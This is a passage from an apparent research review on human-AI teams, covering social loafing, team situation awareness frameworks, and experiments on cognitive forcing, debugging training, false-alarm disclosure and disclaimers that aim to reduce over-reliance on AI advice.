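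People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone. The images were blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took about the same time, and reported similar effort and feelings of responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked at the boards with less attention.

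This may not have been free-riding in the usual sense. Those following the robot had gone through 240 boards without a single unmarked defect, so they had good reason not to expect one and less practice at spotting one than people working alone, who had found defects throughout the experiment. The result is also uncertain, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would put it above 0.05. *Idle Minds*, which reports a series of experiments on human-AI teams, found that the effect of AI on loafing varied.

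People can feel more responsible when they work with an AI than when they work with another person. In an experiment with about 300 people, *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that those with an AI partner rated their own responsibility at an average of 47.8, compared with 40.8 for those with a human partner. This is evidence against the idea that people simply pass responsibility to the machine. But the circuit-board experiment suggests that feeling responsible is not enough to make someone notice a defect.

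People may also do too much when working with an AI. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teammates steered through a series of rings, with different people or an AI controlling pitch and yaw. People with an AI teammate made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate would. Their teams also performed worse. The researchers think people disrupted coordination by trying to compensate for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings. Seven participants in Bowers and colleagues' study similarly sent the AI so many detailed commands that they neglected their own aircraft.

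How much work a person does is a poor measure of whether they are doing their share. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), a field experiment on making advertisements, people teamed with AI agents directly edited the text far less than people teamed with other people, but each submitted 50% more ads. They had probably left some of the writing to the AI, which is not free-riding if they still checked the result.

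### Can individual scores be added up?

All of these awareness measures come from individuals, and adding up their total scores doesn't show which facts the team members both know. Suppose the developer and the agent each need to know four facts, two of which are the same. In one team, each member lacks a fact that only they need. In another, the developer lacks one of the common facts and the agent lacks the other. Everyone scores 75%, but both members of the first team know both common facts, while in the second team each common fact is known to only one member.

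Endsley's approach can handle this example because it looks at which facts each member needs and has, without adding up totals. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) make a deeper objection in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*. They argue that this approach still breaks team awareness down into what individuals know, treats intelligent machines as devices that support human awareness, and explains little about how a team develops and maintains its awareness.

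Their alternative draws on *distributed situation awareness*, a theory in which awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. Members need compatible pictures of the situation, though not identical ones, and a way to pass on information when someone else needs it. The ATSA framework represents this with three connected cycles, one each for the person, the AI and the team. In an individual cycle, a mental model guides action, the action changes the world or gathers information about it, and the result updates the model. The team cycle works the same way, with a joint understanding and joint control of the task. Information and actions pass between the individual cycles and the team cycle.

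The two approaches can produce different results for the same team. Suppose the developer has forgotten the refund format, but the agent displays a warning whenever new code conflicts with it. A test of the developer's knowledge would show a gap, although the team would avoid the mistake. Conversely, the developer might know that the formats conflict, and the agent might have recorded the conflict in its notes, but the bill would still be wrong if neither corrected it. Both could then have perfect individual scores, unless the test also covered who was supposed to act.

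Gao and colleagues are right that exchanges between members matter, but they offer a theory and no experiment. They also claim that changes in team processes won't affect performance as long as joint understanding and joint control remain good. This is hard to test because good joint control is nearly the same thing as good performance. A useful experiment would measure what each member knows and what information passes between them, then check whether the exchanges predict performance better than individual knowledge alone.

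There is some evidence that an AI can change how human teammates interact with each other. In two randomised experiments reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) found that exposure to an AI changed these interactions, including teammates' shared language, attention and mental models. A study that tested only what each person knew about the AI would miss this. The finding supports measuring the team as well as its members, but it doesn't favour ATSA over other theories that include team-level measures.

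Coding agents also make shared awareness harder to measure, because agreement may not last. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* argues that theories of team awareness assume repeated communication will bring members' understanding of the situation closer together. However, an agent may revise its plan halfway through a task or behave differently after an update. A developer and an agent could agree on a refund format in the morning and show perfect shared awareness in a test at noon, but the agent could then change the format in the afternoon while fixing another problem. The paper's argument is theoretical, but it gives researchers a good reason to test awareness again whenever an agent changes its plan.

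## Training, delays and forced checks

A designer can train people beforehand or change the steps they go through before deciding, instead of changing what the AI shows them. Most of these remedies aim to stop people accepting AI output without thinking, so they tend to make people follow the AI less. This reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance unless people get better at telling right output from wrong.

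Suppose an AI reviewer assesses 100 pieces of code and gets 80 right. A developer accepts 90% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. One remedy makes the developer reject a random tenth of the verdicts they would have accepted. Another helps them recognise a third of the wrong verdicts they would have accepted.

| | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Developer's total right |
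|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 60% | 80 |
| More caution | 81% | 54% | 74 |
| Better discrimination | 90% | 40% | 84 |

Both remedies reduce over-reliance, so a study that measured nothing else would recommend both. If a remedy lowers the acceptance of wrong advice by $x$ points and of right advice by $y$ points, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions rises only if

$$(1-a)\,x > a\,y$$

where $a$ is the AI's accuracy. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, $x$ has to be more than four times $y$.

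### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* interrupts people as they make a quick decision. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely examine each of the AI's explanations and instead form a general idea of whether to follow the AI. Forcing is meant to improve people's judgement of the situation by making them look at the case itself.

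The experiment had 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. The researchers tested three kinds of forcing:

- *Answering first*: people made a decision, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
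- *Waiting*: people saw a message for 30 seconds claiming that the AI was processing the image.
- *Asking*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and its explanation straight away or had no AI. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| Help | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
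|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion straight away | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, but it did not raise overall accuracy, and when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people who had no AI. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people's success rate fell from about 72% to 67%. Their rate of following wrong suggestions fell by more, so the gap between the two rates grew from about 8 percentage points to 19, which suggests that people got better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the small loss on right suggestions cancelled most of the gain on wrong ones.

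The benefit did not extend to the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement. For that decision, people followed 26% of wrong suggestions with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong suggestions hardly changed. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly. The AI could not mislead anyone who never clicked the button, so some of the reduction in over-reliance may have come from people deciding without its help.

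People rated the systems with forcing as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not find the task harder. They also trusted and liked these systems slightly less, though not significantly. Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Their main evidence is that people who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. That could also be because people inclined to follow an AI tend to like it more.

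The researchers also split participants in half by need for cognition, or how much they like mentally demanding work. In the upper half, the forcing designs cut the share of wrong ingredient suggestions that people followed from 77% to 57%. In the lower half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mostly help people who already do well. But when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correctly identified ingredients by 21 percentage points in the upper half and 17 in the lower, so the difference in benefit between the halves may be small. Only the upper half trusted and liked the forcing designs less.

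### Newer kinds of forcing

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of psychiatric assessments of violence risk with 373 participants. The three forcing methods in the study failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition (the tendency to enjoy effortful thinking). *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, notes that forcing has sometimes made people more inclined to follow automated advice uncritically.

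Forced checks may work better if they direct attention to something specific. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to pick a step in the plan and work out what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and imagine what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both checks, and a fourth did neither.

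People who looked for assumptions had the lowest rates of both over-reliance and under-reliance. They accepted significantly fewer faulty plans and drafts than people who did the what-if check, who had the highest rate of over-reliance. But they did not do significantly better than people with no check, so the study does not establish that the assumptions check helps. None of the differences in under-reliance were significant. Combining the checks brought no clear benefit. The checks did not clearly increase mental effort. Users thought the what-if check was more helpful.

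The statistics also leave some doubt about the direction of the effect. Ghosh and colleagues report that, after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions check more than halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no check, although feedback given with this check had the highest raw accuracy. The same adjustment made people look more accurate on tasks with errors than on tasks without, which also reversed the raw result. Both reversals would make sense if the codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback were swapped in the analysis. The adjusted result would then favour the check, but the paper does not discuss this possibility.

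### Debugging the AI

Some training targets people's judgement of the AI instead. In their experiment on fake hotel reviews, He and colleagues had 177 of the 234 participants "debug" the system between the two batches of ten reviews. They saw eight more reviews with the AI's verdict and highlights on the words that had influenced it. They corrected the highlighting where they thought it was wrong and judged whether the verdict was right. The system then showed them whether the verdict was right and which words they had missed. The aim was to teach people that both the advice and its explanation could be unreliable, and to help them recognise when.

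| Measure | Before debugging | After debugging |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer (RAIR) | 38% | 30% |
| Kept a right first answer after wrong advice (RSR) | 64% | 61% |
| Final accuracy | 67% | 63% |

Under-reliance rose, and over-reliance did not fall. People still underestimated the AI's score by about two reviews in ten. He et al. suggest that seeing the AI's mistakes early left a bad first impression. The group that saw the mistakes first did switch to correct advice less often (RAIR fell from 43% to 29%), but the order of the reviews had no significant effect overall.

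The choice of reviews may be a better explanation. The AI was wrong on four of the eight debugging reviews but only 20% of the others, so anyone who took the exercise as representative would have learned to trust the AI too little. The tutorial on logic questions had the same weakness. The exercise also showed people that highlighted words could mislead. That gave them a reason to doubt the explanations in general but didn't show them which verdicts were wrong.

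Debugging may not have caused the decline. The other 57 participants judged the same eight reviews without feedback, and changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the groups. Fatigue in both groups may have caused it instead, since the study took 51 minutes on average rather than the planned 30. People who did the debugging rated it as mentally demanding.

### Warning people about false alarms

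A much cheaper remedy is to tell people what kind of mistake a system tends to make. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, asked 70 people, all novices, to look for mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half the images contained a mine. An automated system marked suspected mines and was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but the settings produced different errors:

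| Setting | False alarms (50 images without a mine) | Missed mines (50 images with one) | Alarms that were right | "No mine" results that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | 87% | 80% |
| High false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | 79% | 88% |

This information should help people decide which outputs to doubt. They should be warier of alarms at the high setting and of findings of nothing at the low setting. This could reduce reliance on the less reliable output at each setting without making people distrust all of the system's output.

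Half the participants learned which setting was in use and how many false alarms to expect. The others reported mines more readily when the system gave more alarms, although mines were no more common. The informed participants were about equally ready to report a mine at both settings. They trusted the system more than the others did, but were no better at telling images with mines from images without.

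Knocton and colleagues do not report how often people accepted correct and false alarms, so the effect on each type of reliance error is unknown. The instructions may also have weakened the remedy by overstating the false alarm rate. They listed it as 24% or 12% of trials, but those percentages applied only to images without a mine, and the true rates were 12% and 6% of all trials. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people what percentage of alarms are correct, which would be easier to act on.

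The system offered little benefit. Accuracy was 81–82% with it and 84% in an unaided round after people had practised. When an aid isn't improving performance, greater trust in it without better discrimination is a doubtful gain.

### Comparing six kinds of support

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six decision supports for people choosing which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. Each of the 108 participants made 20 choices, first alone, then with an AI's suggestion, and finally with one of the supports, so only 18 people used each support.

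The published counts show that people could not tell good advice from bad, which is the problem the supports had to correct. People switched 42% of the time when they had started with the wrong meal and the AI suggested the right one, and 46% of the time when they had started with the right meal and the AI suggested the wrong one. The suggestion still raised their accuracy from about 65% to 68%, because the AI was right 77.5% of the time.

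Four supports had no significant effect on accuracy: asking people to rate their own and the AI's confidence, asking them questions written by an AI, showing them a chart of past performance, and giving them one of two kinds of explanation. The other kind of explanation helped, but the article is inconsistent about whether it was the written or the visual one. The article is also inconsistent about whether the questions improved reliance, and about whether the questions or the chart reduced trust.

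Showing confidence levels for both the AI and the user helped most clearly. It raised accuracy and improved a measure that compared how often people followed right and wrong suggestions. However, a language model estimated the user's confidence, and Chen and colleagues had included the correct answer in its instructions, so the display may have given people a hint that no real system could provide. Nobody made a third choice without new support, so some of the improvement could have come from looking at the meals again. The study is weak evidence for confidence displays, and its groups were too small to show that the other supports don't help.

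### Less reliance or better reliance?

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tests the trade-off most directly. Its 400 participants answered two LSAT questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o. Answering first is already a kind of cognitive forcing, and the study tested three remedies on top of it. One was a disclaimer urging people to verify the advice, and another highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high. The third gave guidance without stating the answer, so people had to work it out.

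The remedies reduced over-reliance, but generally also made people follow good advice less. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and worsened people's opinion of the advice. Withholding the answer helped people keep their own correct answers on both tasks, but made them significantly slower. People also tended to gain more confidence after choosing wrongly between their own answer and the model's, so their confidence did not indicate whether a remedy had worked.

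Bo and colleagues tested the disclaimer with only two questions per task, so their result may not apply more widely. Still, warnings could plausibly help most when people can check the advice. People can reread an LSAT argument, but they can't count beans hidden in the middle of a jar. Likewise, anyone who looked for the main source of carbohydrates in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment could see it.

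Cognitive forcing for the choice of ingredient and the disclaimer on LSAT questions are the best candidates for helping people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, but the evidence for each comes from a single task. Debugging and disclosure of false alarms did not improve this ability, and neither extra time nor calibration feedback clearly did.

A remedy that only makes people more cautious can be worthwhile if accepting a mistake does much more harm than rejecting good work. In the code-review example, being more cautious means people catch an average of 1.2 more wrong verdicts but also reject 7.2 more right ones. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict does more than six times as much harm as rejecting a right one. For the billing code, it might be better to require a test that includes a refund before the developer can accept the work. A 30-second wait would help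 only if the developer used it to think about refunds.
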